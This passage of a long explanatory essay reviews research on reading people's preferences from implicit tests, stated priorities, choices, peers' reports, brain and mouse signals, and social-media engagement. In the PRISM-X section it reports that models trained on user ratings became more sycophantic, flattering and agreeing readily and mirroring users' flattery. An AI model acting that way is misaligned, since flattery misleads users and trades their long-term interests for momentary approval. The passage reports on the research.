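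Three large reviews disagree about how well the IAT predicts behaviour. *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, 2009) covered many subjects, including consumer preferences. *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* (Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) focused on race and ethnicity. *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, 2018), which two of the test's inventors helped write, included discrimination of all kinds.

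The last column of the table converts each average correlation into the chance that someone with an above-average test score also shows above-average bias in behaviour, assuming both follow bell curves. A useless test would give 50%.

| Review | Participants | Average correlation | Chance of above-average bias in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues | 14,900 | 0.27 | 59% |
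| Oswald and colleagues | 5,433 | 0.14 | 54% |
| Kurdi and colleagues | 36,071 | 0.10 | 53% |

According to Greenwald (2015), the first two reviews differ mostly because the 2009 review counted only correlations that researchers had reason to expect, while the 2013 review also counted many that no theory predicted. Greenwald adds that even the smaller correlation could matter to society, since a slight bias can affect many people at once or the same person many times. That is a good reason to study the test, but it doesn't make the test a useful guide to any one person.

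Kurdi and colleagues found that results varied so much that a single average could mislead. They expected 90% of true correlations to fall between −0.14 and 0.32. The typical study had only 40 participants, too few to reliably detect any correlation below 0.43. The average correlation was 0.37 in 13 studies with the most favourable methods, such as a close match between the attitude and the behaviour, and 0.02 in six studies with the least favourable. Because the researchers identified those methods in the same data, new studies that use them might find a weaker correlation than 0.37.

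It also matters whether the test improves on predictions made by asking people directly. Kurdi and colleagues found that implicit and stated attitudes each added a little predictive power beyond the other. Meissner and colleagues judged the test's added predictive power negligible in a 2019 review quoted by Replication Index. In the 2009 review, stated attitudes predicted behaviour better on average, with a correlation of 0.36, but did worse on sensitive topics, where people may hide their views. Few people have reason to hide their opinion of a thriller, so the stated preference would probably be the better guide for Ruth's films.

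If implicit attitudes cause behaviour, changing a person's score might change what she does. *Reducing implicit racial preferences* (Lai, Skinner and colleagues, 2016) tested nine ways of lowering scores on 6,321 people. All nine, including a sham procedure, lowered scores immediately, but none still had an effect hours or days later. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Many procedures changed scores slightly, but they generally changed behaviour only trivially, and the changes in scores did not explain the changes in behaviour.

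Implicit attitudes may still affect behaviour. Most of the studies used a single brief session, and the participants were mostly university students. A small, temporary change in implicit attitudes might have had an effect on behaviour that was too small to detect.

### The bias of crowds

Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2017), in *The Bias of Crowds*, proposed that implicit bias belongs more to situations than to individuals. They started from three puzzles. Group averages are stable even though individual scores are not. Children show about as much bias as adults, which is odd if scores change within weeks. And individual scores predict behaviour only weakly, while the average score for a place strongly predicts behaviour there.

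Payne and Vuletich explain this by arguing that the test measures which ideas come to mind most easily at that moment. They give the example of someone who reads the words "Mohammed" and "mosque" and then completes the fragment "ter___". She may think of "terrorist" because she knows a common stereotype, whether or not she believes it. A place with large racial inequalities keeps prompting such associations in the people who live there. Payne and Vuletich compare this to a wave passing through a stadium. It is easier to predict when people will stand up by watching the wave than by studying each fan.

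The most direct evidence comes from a reanalysis of one of Lai and colleagues' experiments, conducted on 18 university campuses. Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021), in *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, report that the correlation between earlier and later scores was 0.25 for individuals and 0.72 for campus averages. With only 18 campuses, the correlation for campus averages could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

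Average scores over larger areas are also related to history and social outcomes. In *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism*, Galvan and Payne (2024) report that White residents have higher pro-White scores in places that once relied more on slavery. Other researchers have linked regional scores to racial gaps in police shootings and infant health. But *Legacies of Hate* found lower scores in counties where the Ku Klux Klan had once been active, contrary to the prediction registered before the study.

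### Noisy individuals or biased places?

Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, replied that ordinary measurement error explains the puzzles. In their view, each person has an attitude, the test measures it badly, and averaging removes the errors. If somewhat more biased people happen to live in the same places, the averages will be stable and predictive even though the attitudes belong to individuals.

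A short calculation shows how averaging can produce the campus result. Let c be the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between campuses, p the share from lasting differences between students on the same campus, and n the number of students per campus. The correlation between a campus's average on two occasions is

(c + p/n) / (c + (1 − c)/n).

For a single student, the correlation is c + p, here 0.25. If campuses do not differ, c is zero and the averages are no more stable than individual scores. Payne and colleagues found this too when they shuffled students at random into imaginary campuses. But with about 270 students per campus, the correlation for campus averages reaches 0.72 when c is only 0.6%. The averages are therefore more stable than individual scores only if campuses really differ, but even tiny differences can be enough.

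Connor and Evers made a similar point by averaging scores by day of the week. Bias was slightly higher on Sundays and lowest on Fridays, and the daily averages had a retest correlation of 0.95. The day of the week explained about 0.01% of the variation in individual scores, compared with 6% for a person's earlier score. Connor and Evers thought it absurd to conclude that implicit bias is a property of days of the week. Payne and colleagues answered that the effect could matter a great deal if discrimination also rose on Sundays across a country. They added that the two sides agree on the statistics, and that they had never claimed that places differ more than people do, only that the differences between places are more reliable.

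In another test, Connor and Evers removed the highest scorers from high-bias campuses and the lowest scorers from low-bias ones, and the stability of the averages fell. They concluded that the stability came from individuals. Payne and colleagues replied that some of those students might score high because they walk past the same Confederate monument every day. Following students who change campuses would help separate the two explanations.

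There is also evidence of lasting personal attitudes. In *Who Starts the Wave?*, Granados Samayoa and Fazio (2017) describe a study of White first-year students randomly assigned Black roommates by their university. A different implicit test, taken early in the autumn, predicted how long the roommates stayed together that academic year. This is hard to explain if bias is only a passing state of mind. Rivers and colleagues add that somebody must have held a bias before a society could build it into its institutions. They think implicit tests measure both the person and her surroundings, which fits the evidence better than the view that they measure only one or the other.

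### Treating a score as a hidden preference

Suppose Ruth's streaming service gives her an IAT that pairs thrillers and documentaries with pleasant and unpleasant words. She responds faster when documentaries share a key with pleasant words. Even if the result were precise, it might show only that she knows documentaries have a better reputation.

Michael Olson and Russell Fazio found this problem with food. In an experiment that Granados Samayoa and Fazio describe, people who took a standard IAT appeared to prefer apples to candy. Others showed no clear preference when they took a version that replaced "pleasant" and "unpleasant" with "I like" and "I don't like" and didn't tell them when they made a mistake. Scores on the standard test apparently reflected the common opinion that apples are good for people.

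Even opinions that people reject can affect their scores on the standard test. In another experiment, participants learned that one of two unfamiliar objects was clearly better, then watched two boys make mistaken comments about them. The participants judged the boys foolish, but their preference for the better object still shrank on the standard IAT, although not on the personalised version. A service that used the standard test could therefore mistake a group preference for Ruth's own.

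Correcting for noise would not solve this. If the retest correlation is 0.25, shrinkage gives her single score a weight of 0.25 and the average of other people's scores a weight of 0.75. The estimate of her supposed hidden preference would be more accurate, but it would be based mostly on other people's results. She would have to take the test about 12 times, with independent errors, for her own scores to have a weight of 0.8.

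The preference may not be hidden either. Granados Samayoa and Fazio cite research in which people's reports of their gut reactions correlated with their implicit scores. The service could ask Ruth separately for her first reaction and her considered opinion, then let her choose which one it should use.

### A stranger's report and a person's own forecast

Other people's preferences can still help predict what someone will enjoy. In *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009) compared two ways of making such predictions. Women at a university each had a five-minute speed date with a male student, and predicted beforehand how much they would enjoy it. Some based this on information about the man, such as a profile and a photograph. Others knew only how much another woman, a stranger to them, had enjoyed her date with him. Afterwards each woman rated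 how much she had enjoyed her own date.

The women who had only the stranger's report made more accurate predictions. The paper's abstract gives a sample of 25 women and Time reports 33; the difference may be the women who dated first and supplied the reports. In a second experiment, 88 students predicted how they would feel about a peer's evaluation of them, and they were again more accurate when they knew another student's reaction than when they had information about the event. *Pleasure by Proxy*, an article in Harvard Magazine, puts the improvement at 30 to 60 percent.

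Participants and independent judges both expected the opposite. The Harvard Crimson's *Psych Study Investigates Predictors of Happiness* reports the researchers' explanation that when people imagine an event, they picture the features that are certain to occur and leave out others that are only likely. Someone who has been through the event has reacted to all of its features.

How far the result extends depends on how much people's tastes overlap. Suppose two people's enjoyment varies equally, and let h again be the share of that variation that comes from the shared component. If Ruth copies the average report of n strangers, her expected squared error, as a multiple of the variance of her enjoyment, is

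(1 − h)(1 + 1/n).

If h is the share of variation in taste that people have in common, copying one stranger's report gives an expected squared error of 2(1 − h), measured in units of the variance. Copying therefore beats always guessing the average only when h is more than one half. Leder and colleagues found that private taste made up 40% of the variation for faces and 75% for abstract art. With those shares, copying one stranger gives a typical error of 0.89 standard deviations for faces and 1.22 for abstract art, compared with 1 for guessing the average. Consulting many strangers lowers the errors to 0.63 and 0.87 at best.

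The speed-dating sample was also small, and the women knew little about the men. A photograph and a profile are much weaker evidence than Ruth's ratings of the last fifty thrillers she watched. The experiment therefore supports using peers' reports when someone faces an unfamiliar experience, which is when a recommender has the least evidence about what they will enjoy.

The result gives the friends no reason to overrule Ruth's two-star rating. Gilbert and colleagues found that people can be poor at predicting how much they will enjoy something, but they judged every prediction by what the woman herself said after the date. Ruth rated the film after seeing it, so her rating is the kind of evidence the researchers treated as the correct answer.

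Even an accurate forecast of enjoyment doesn't settle what a person should choose. A woman might expect a dull date and go anyway because she had promised a friend, or turn down a pleasant one because she was seeing someone else. A service can tell Ruth that people with similar taste loved the sequel and leave her to decide whether to watch it.

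## Experiments on AI systems taught by statements, choices and brain signals

Ruth can easily decide about one film herself, but people are starting to hand series of decisions to AI agents, programs that act for them without asking them to approve each step. Recent experiments have compared how well AI systems learn from a person's statements, her choices, other people's ratings and signals from her body. Most measure how well a system predicts or pleases the person, so they are more relevant to the prediction question than to the authority question.

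### Instructions against choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, asked 267 American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Each person then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between similar lotteries for her, and could look back at her own choices while writing. Finally, she chose from 13 new pairs herself. Part of her pay depended on a lottery that either she or one of her agents had picked, so she had a reason to choose and write carefully.

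The agents all ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and differed only in what they knew about the person.

| What the agent knew | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of her choices, both between easy pairs | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| A description of her preferences that Claude wrote from her choices | 73% |
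| All 13 of her choices | 74% |

Claude predicted slightly more accurately from the choices than from the instructions, getting about 9.6 of 13 questions right instead of 9.2. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A standard economic formula for attitudes to risk, fitted to the same 13 choices, was right 75% of the time, so Claude used the choices about as well as economists normally can.

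Two choices were enough to match the written instructions, as long as they came from the harder pairs. In the easy pairs, one lottery was plainly better, so nearly everyone chose it and the choice gave little information about the person.

Ellis and Huang attribute the gap to people's difficulty in describing what they want. Their evidence is that descriptions Claude wrote from each person's choices worked almost as well as the choices themselves, so words can convey most of what the choices reveal. This doesn't show that people knew these things about themselves, because Claude had their choices to work from. Claude's descriptions were more than six times as long as the human ones and used the words "expected" and "value" far more often, while people wrote more about the "highest" prize or the "chance" of winning. The writer's skill also matters, since GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, did no better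 when acting on descriptions it wrote itself than when acting on people's own instructions.

The choices helped most with people whose attitude to risk was hard to sum up. In an example with invented amounts, someone might take a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $45, yet prefer a 20% chance of $45 to a 25% chance of $30. The standard theory of rational choice rules this out, since the second pair offers the same amounts with both chances divided by four. Ellis and Huang looked for up to four such reversals in each person's choices. Each reversal lowered accuracy by about 4.1 percentage points for the agent with instructions and 2.6 for the agent with choices. Among people with no reversals, the two agents did about equally well.

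The average also doesn't show that instructions worked better for some people. The agent with choices was more accurate for 46% of participants, the agent with instructions was more accurate for 28%, and the two tied for the rest.

People could not reliably tell which agent suited them. Before seeing any results, they had to pick one of the two to act for them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than guessing. With roughly 195 people in that comparison, the true figure could plausibly be as high as 63%, so they may have had some insight. Most picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong. Those who trusted their own instructions expected the agent taught by instructions to do better, but on average the agent taught by choices did.

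When a person's instructions and her past choices pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' training methods explain the difference, but their experiment could not test this. Whatever the cause, the product a person uses partly determines whether the AI follows her instructions or her past choices when they conflict.

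The experiment favoured choices in one respect, because the test used more lotteries of the same kind. Two of them repeated earlier pairs with the prizes multiplied by ten. Instructions can also cover new situations, as when a traveller who has never used a booking agent tells it to avoid overnight flights. The experiment also treated people's later choices as the correct answers, so it could not detect a case like Jill's, in which a person wants help choosing differently from before.

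### Stated priorities against ratings

Chatbot users often state priorities, such as wanting answers to be factual, safe or creative, instead of rules. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested whether such priorities match how people rate actual answers. They used PRISM, a public dataset for which researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023. Participants first rated how important various qualities of an AI system's answers were to them. They then held about six conversations each and scored answers from up to four models to each opening message. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 answers from 21 models.

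Length had the strongest link with the scores, although the survey had no question about it. Among answers to the same message, those one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher out of 100, even after Chen and colleagues adjusted for which model wrote them. Lists and headings were linked to scores 1.9 points higher, and phrases typical of a refusal were linked to scores 2.1 points lower.

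Whether people's priorities matched their scores depended on how the researchers measured each quality. In one analysis they used features of the text, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words for "factual and informative". People who gave a quality high priority gave answers that did well on its text measure only 0.08 extra points on average, which was indistinguishable from zero. In another analysis the researchers used each model's reputation, meaning how other participants had judged its answers on that quality, and the difference was 0.93 points. This difference disappeared when they deliberately mismatched priorities and reputations, for instance by pairing a priority on one quality with a reputation for another.

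Poor measurement is a likelier explanation for the results of the text analysis than people not knowing what they value. The count of numbers and capitalised words in an answer was almost unrelated to whether participants found it factual, whereas the answer's length was related. But a model's reputation also averages many people's judgements, which makes it a steadier measure than any feature of a single answer, and Chen and colleagues cannot fully separate these explanations. The models' reputations for different qualities were also closely related, so a model that people thought factual usually seemed helpful too.

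The result suggests that an AI system can use other people's opinions to interpret a user's preference without counting them as votes. If Ruth tells a chatbot that she wants factual answers, other users' judgements can help it work out what people mean by "factual", while her own statement determines how much weight it gives to being factual.

Participants' specific requests predicted how they judged length better than their general priorities did. Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find requests for shorter or longer answers in participants' written comments. People who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less credit for length in later ones. The relative importance they had assigned to the seven surveyed qualities did not predict this. The rules caught only about a fifth of such requests, so the true link could be stronger or weaker.

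Personal information hardly helped to predict which of two answers a person would score higher. A formula that used the same weights for everyone ordered 65.8% of new pairs correctly. Adding a person's past comments or their record with particular models helped most, but each raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points. Stated priorities made no detectable difference, and demographic details made the predictions slightly worse. A more flexible formula with no personal information raised accuracy by 1.11 points over the same 65.8% baseline.

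### One model for everyone or one for each person

It is easier to test whether a model can predict someone's ratings than whether it can produce answers they like better. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the second ability in *PRISM-X*. In September 2025, they invited PRISM participants back to try models trained on the ratings those participants had given two years before. The 530 people from 52 countries who took part compared four models without knowing which was which.

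The researchers started with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and left one version unchanged. They trained a second version on everyone's PRISM ratings together, using direct preference optimisation. They trained a third on the same ratings but kept track of who gave each one. For each person, this training produced ten "soft tokens", strings of numbers that the model reads before that person's message as if they were words. The soft tokens are mixtures of building blocks shared by all users, so this method also draws on other people's ratings, much as matrix factorisation does. The fourth version received a written description of the user instead of extra training. For some groups, the description covered only demographic details, while for others it also summarised the user's stated preferences and past ratings. Some groups had a larger Llama model.

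Participants picked their favourite after one reply from each model. After longer conversations, they rated the models from 0 to 100 and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, though no money changed hands.

| Model | First choice after one reply | Rating, compared with the unmodified model | Weekly price, compared with the unmodified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on individual ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 points | +$0.43 |
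| Trained on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 points | +$0.33 |
| Unmodified | 22.0% | – | – |
| Given a description of the user | 17.7% | −3.6 points | −$0.22 |

Most of the benefit came from training on human ratings, whichever version was used. When one of the two trained models won a trial, it was the individual version only 53% of the time. Its 1.46-point lead in ratings was statistically significant, but its lead in first choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. People's rankings after longer conversations showed no reliable difference.

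The poor results from written descriptions are not strong evidence against telling a chatbot what one wants. The models given descriptions wrote shorter replies, which explains much of their penalty, and Kirk and colleagues expect larger commercial models to use descriptions better.

People's behaviour was a poor guide to their explicit judgements. The researchers recorded which model each person wrote to first after the opening replies, and how much she wrote to each. These measures matched the favourite from her explicit judgements only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks among four models. Ratings and prices, both explicit, agreed 72% of the time. Behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal a truer preference, since a person may write more to a model because she likes it or because it keeps misunderstanding her.

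Training also made the models more *sycophantic*, which means too ready to agree, flatter and avoid disagreement. Another language model, GPT-5.4, graded the replies from 1 to 10. The trained models scored 0.50 points higher for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for behaving like a friend instead of a tool. People gave higher ratings to replies with more of either trait. With length and the other graded traits held equal, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with 2.25 more rating points.

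If that link is causal, the added sycophancy raised the ratings by only about 1 point. The models also became more specific, which by the same calculation raised the ratings about twice as much. Most of the improvement therefore probably didn't come from flattery. But the experiment measured reactions within minutes, and Kirk and colleagues warn that qualities people reward in a short test may serve them badly over months. They also found that when a user became more flattering, the model tended to flatter more in its next reply, and vice versa.

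The researchers repeated the experiment with simulated users, which many developers use because they are cheap. They gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, each participant's profile and asked it to play that person. Its rankings gave nearly the same average order of the four models as the human rankings, but it predicted individual favourites poorly. It picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time when it read that person's own conversations, and 32% when it held the conversations itself. For comparison, participants' own ratings and rankings of the same four conversations agreed on the favourite 69% of the time.

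### Why personal data added so little

The small gain from individual training has at least three possible explanations. People may want much the same things from a chatbot, six conversations may be too few to learn how someone differs from others, or the methods may be weak.

Training on pooled ratings pleased a varied group of people, partly because their preferences were similar, and there was no sign that merging their conflicting wishes had cancelled the benefit. But people differed in how much they valued longer answers. Chen and colleagues estimated that this preference averaged 0.23 on a standardised scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If it follows a bell curve, about 9% of people would favour the shorter of two otherwise similar answers.

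Six conversations are nowhere near enough to identify those people. When Chen and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately from two random halves of her conversations, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated. They then simulated people who really did differ by the amounts above, and the correlation for length was still only 0.044. Half a history is about three conversations, so by the shrinkage rule the group average is worth roughly

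3 × (1 − 0.044) / 0.044 ≈ 65

conversations of a person's own. With only six, her own record would deserve less than 10% of the weight. This is a rough figure for one feature, the one on which people differed most, and it assumes that what she wants stays the same.

The methods were probably inadequate too. The 1.11-point gain from a more flexible formula shows that simpler ones had missed patterns in the same data. *PRISM-X* tried only one way of training for individuals, on a small model. It used ratings of answers that the original researchers had asked models to keep under 50 words, so a model could not learn from those ratings which people enjoy long essays. Kirk and colleagues add that the pooled model may already have adapted to people indirectly. If people who ask about a subject tend to like one style of answer, the model can learn to use that style for that subject without knowing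 who is asking.

An experiment with far more data per person found a larger role for individual differences. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including the years of life they stood to gain and their number of dependent children. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions of 60 choices each. Models that learned from a single person's choices made fewer errors than one that learned from everybody's. The pooled model was also a different kind of program, an old language model called GPT-2, so pooling may not explain all of the difference. Still, the result supports the view that scarce data are a large part of the problem in PRISM, where each conversation was also about a new subject.

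More data can improve predictions only up to a point, because people's own judgements vary. Keswani and colleagues showed participants six of the pairs twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved difficult trade-offs. If someone gives her usual answer to a hard pair only 80% of the time, even a perfect account of her preferences cannot predict more than 80% of her answers to it. The individual models' error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group of people than for the most stable. For the least stable group, predictions also tended to get worse over time.

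Some of this variation may come from people changing their minds. Many participants relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions, perhaps because they had grown tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues point out that a system should probably ignore a change caused by tiredness and adopt one that reflects what people had worked out, but that it can't tell the two apart from the choices alone. Asking people for their reasons might help to distinguish them.

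People's general statements about their preferences appear more stable than their judgements of particular answers. In *PRISM-X*, 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI system should behave still reflected their preferences, although nearly half edited it when given the chance. People can easily keep endorsing a broad description because it is compatible with many different judgements of particular answers.

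### Brain, eye and mouse signals

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1% to 3% of users rate a chatbot's answers. Signals that people give off anyway would be far more plentiful, and several teams have tried to use them. Of the six attempts described here, only the one by Chang and colleagues reportedly did better than explicit ratings, and it did not compare the two on equal terms.

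In one study, researchers recorded online workers' mouse movements and tracked their gaze with webcams while the workers compared pairs of chatbot answers and marked which they preferred. The analysis covers 59 workers and 695 pairs. A program given only the text picked the preferred answer about 55% of the time, hardly better than guessing. One that used the mouse and gaze data was right 64% of the time. Workers tended to spend longer on an answer they liked and to read more of it.

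The 64% is probably too high. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the pairs on which they later tested the program. Before that selection, accuracy was 61%. Some measurements also covered the moments when workers marked their preferences, so the pointer's path may have partly revealed the answer.

The team then trained eight small language models on the program's guesses, and another language model scored the results from 1 to 10. Guesses from a version of the program without gaze data raised the average score by 0.35, while the workers' actual preferences raised it by only 0.11, even though more than a third of the guesses were wrong. This may be because the team used different training formulas for the two. The formula for the guesses gave more weight to those the program was more confident in, but the workers' answers came without confidence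 figures.

The score also measured the general quality of the new answers, not whether these workers liked them. Guesses based on mouse and gaze data together were the most accurate but raised the score by only 0.19. A higher score therefore doesn't mean that a model has learned the workers' preferences better.

Two teams used EEG to predict judgements that their participants had also given explicitly. In *VLFEEDBACK-EEG*, 21 people compared pairs of answers from AI models that handle both images and text. The EEG recordings were more useful than random noise used in their place, but adding them to an existing reward model did not make it more accurate.

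Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, had ten people mark AI-generated images as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, in 130 trials each. The best classifier of their EEG signals matched their verdicts 81% of the time. That figure excludes trials in which a person changed their verdict on a second look, which are presumably the hardest to classify. The researchers then had a language model rewrite the request whenever the classifier's output suggested that a viewer was dissatisfied, and the image generator produced a new image. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the generator, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% to 92%.

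That improvement was measured against the first image alone, so any way of asking for another attempt would have helped. If each attempt had an independent 65% chance of success, a person with a "try again" button would be satisfied within three attempts 96% of the time. Zhang and colleagues intend their method for people who cannot speak or move, and who may be unable to use a button. But all ten participants were healthy, and the classifier learned from their explicit verdicts. Someone who cannot give verdicts would need a classifier trained on other people, which may not work for her.

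The labels in the remaining experiments did not record the participants' preferences. *Cognitive Feedback* (Harada and Oseki, 2025) used EEG from 12 people who had read about 400 sentences from film reviews. An existing dataset labelled each sentence as positive, negative or neutral, which does not show whether a participant would want to see the film. A program using only the text picked the more positive of two sentences 79.3% of the time. Adding EEG raised this to 82.9%, while adding random noise lowered it to 75.4%. In the most direct comparison with explicit feedback in the EEG work, the researchers then trained a language model to write positive reviews, and the EEG-based version did about as well as one trained on explicit ratings.

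Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, trained a simulated robot arm using a brain response that tends to occur when a person sees a mistake. A classifier estimated the probability of this response, and the arm received a larger reward when the probability was low, along with rewards tied to the task. The arm learned better than with a reward for the task alone, and often nearly as well as with a detailed human-designed reward. Kim did not compare this method with explicit ratings. The brain recordings came from 12 people who had earlier watched a real robot, not the arm that was learning. The classifier had learned to detect the robot's errors, which everyone watching might recognise, rather than anyone's taste in how a robot should move.

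In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues tested whether infrared recordings of blood oxygen in people's brains could show how well an AI agent was performing. On a score that balances missed cases against false alarms, their classifiers averaged 67% when distinguishing two levels of performance and 46% when distinguishing more. Here too, the classifiers' answers were checked against the agent's performance. Extra training on a small sample of a new person's data improved the results, which suggests that these brain signals differ from person to person.

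None of these experiments shows that brain or body signals are a better guide to a person's preferences than her own judgment. A fair test would train two models in the same way, one on her ratings and the other on her signals, and then have her use both for several weeks without knowing which was which. She would also need a way to report that she later regretted something she had enjoyed, or the test would again count whatever pleased her at the time as what she wanted.

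## What deployed feeds and chatbots learned from their users' behaviour

The experiments described so far mostly involved a few hundred people and research systems. Companies that run social media feeds and chatbots adjust their products based on reactions from millions of people. If a company misreads those reactions, the mistake reaches everyone who uses the product. OpenAI made such a mistake in April 2025, and an audit suggests that Twitter's feed had a similar problem.

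### What Twitter's users thought of their timelines

Social media feeds mostly rank posts by predicted *engagement*, meaning reactions such as likes, replies, reposts and time spent looking. In effect, they treat engagement as a revealed preference. In April 2023 Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten such reactions, including whether a user would stay on a tweet for at least two minutes. Users could switch to a chronological timeline of tweets from accounts they followed.

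In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, in print 2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared Twitter's algorithmic and chronological timelines for 806 American users in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for her. The researchers mixed these with the ten latest tweets from accounts she followed, then asked which emotions each tweet's author expressed and which ones she felt. For political tweets, they also asked whether the author was hostile to opponents and how the tweet affected her view of the side she opposed. Finally, they recorded her stated preference by asking whether she wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

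The table gives the average difference between the timelines in standard deviations. The last column converts this difference into the chance that a random tweet from the algorithm's timeline scores higher than a random one from the chronological timeline, assuming scores follow bell curves. If the timelines were alike, the chance would be 50%.

| Judgement | Algorithm's timeline compared with chronological | Chance of a higher score |
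|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | 63% |
| Anger the author expressed, political tweets | +0.75 | 70% |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | 58% |
| Author's hostility to political opponents | +0.24 | 57% |
| Reader's opinion of the side she opposed | −0.17 | 45% |
| Reader wanted tweets like it | +0.06 | 52% |
| Reader wanted tweets like it, political tweets | −0.18 | 45% |

Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm's timeline, so their revealed preferences favoured it. But they said they liked its tweets only slightly more than the chronological ones, and its political tweets less. Readers also felt a little happier after the algorithm's tweets than after the chronological ones, so it did not select only for anger.

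Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and fewer attacks on the user's own side than the algorithm's timeline, but about as many attacks on the user's opponents. It also contained fewer tweets from those opponents. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make a feed more pleasant by making it more one-sided.

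The researchers reduced this drawback by breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility when a reader had rated several equally. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. The improvement came from a value the researchers added, since the readers' ratings gave no reason to prefer one tied tweet to another.

The pool of twenty tweets was small, and the algorithm had picked about half of them. A real feed could search for polite tweets from the other political side, which readers might welcome. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Their politics may have affected how they judged the feelings of the tweets' authors, but judgements of the same tweets by GPT-4, an OpenAI model, gave similar results.

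### How X ranks posts now

Twitter became X in July 2023 and has since rebuilt its ranking system. The description that X (2026) published with its code in May explains that a neural network adapted from the chatbot Grok reads a user's history of likes, replies and other reactions. For each post, it predicts the probability of 15 actions. The post's main score is

score = sum of (weight of each action × its predicted probability),

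with negative weights for unwelcome actions such as blocking the author. Researchers complained that an earlier release of the code revealed too little to be useful, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In August X published the weights as well, as Slashdot reported.

X keeps changing the weights. According to Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentator's reading of the code from December 2026, a like is worth 0.708 points and pressing "not interested" is worth −55.72. A 1% chance that Ruth would press that button cancels out a 79% chance that she would like the post. In August the penalty was 43.2 points. Pressing the button is a stated preference, so X now gives explicit objections more weight, although it usually has to predict them.

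However, a heavy penalty may not be enough. The formula Twitter published in 2023 gave a high weight to predicted negative feedback, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* If people rarely give such feedback, even a large penalty has little effect on most posts. Someone may also reply angrily to a post without telling X that she wants fewer like it.

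X is trying to discourage some of this engagement. Mick reports that its code now identifies posts that solicit replies and should give them no credit for the replies they attract, though he could not confirm that this rule was in force. Elon Musk, who owns X, has also described new models that predict how long people will view a post and whether they will finish reading it, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). These models still predict behaviour, which can include finishing a post that infuriates the reader.

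More recent research on X is consistent with the Twitter audit. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 users about 19 basic values and compared their answers with the posts in their feeds. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that fitted them (Stanford HAI, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). The researchers attribute this to people tending to engage more with posts they disagree with. Both studies predate the December weights, so neither can show whether X's latest changes have helped.

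A feed like this one predicts Ruth's reactions from her own history, but it learned how to interpret that history from everybody's reactions. If each reaction counts equally in training, a person who reacts 200 times a day has 100 times as much influence as one who reacts twice. The company then decides how much weight to give each kind of reaction.

The most active users also write many of the posts. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a two-month experiment with an algorithm that gave less prominence to "super-posters" and toxic posts and more to constructive ones. People saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform about as much. Because the algorithm made all three changes together, the experiment does not show how much of the effect came from demoting super-posters.

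### Asking viewers about the videos they watched

Meta has tried to correct its behavioural signals by asking people directly. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Meta asks viewers, after randomly chosen videos, to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video matches their interests. People rate only a tiny fraction of videos, so Meta trained a small model to predict their ratings for the rest. That model relies heavily on the main system's existing predictions of what people will do. Meta then modestly boosts videos with a high predicted rating and moves those with a low one down.

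Meta compared the new model with the rule it had previously used to guess people's interests:

| Measure | Old rule | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| All predictions that were correct | 59.5% | 71.5% |
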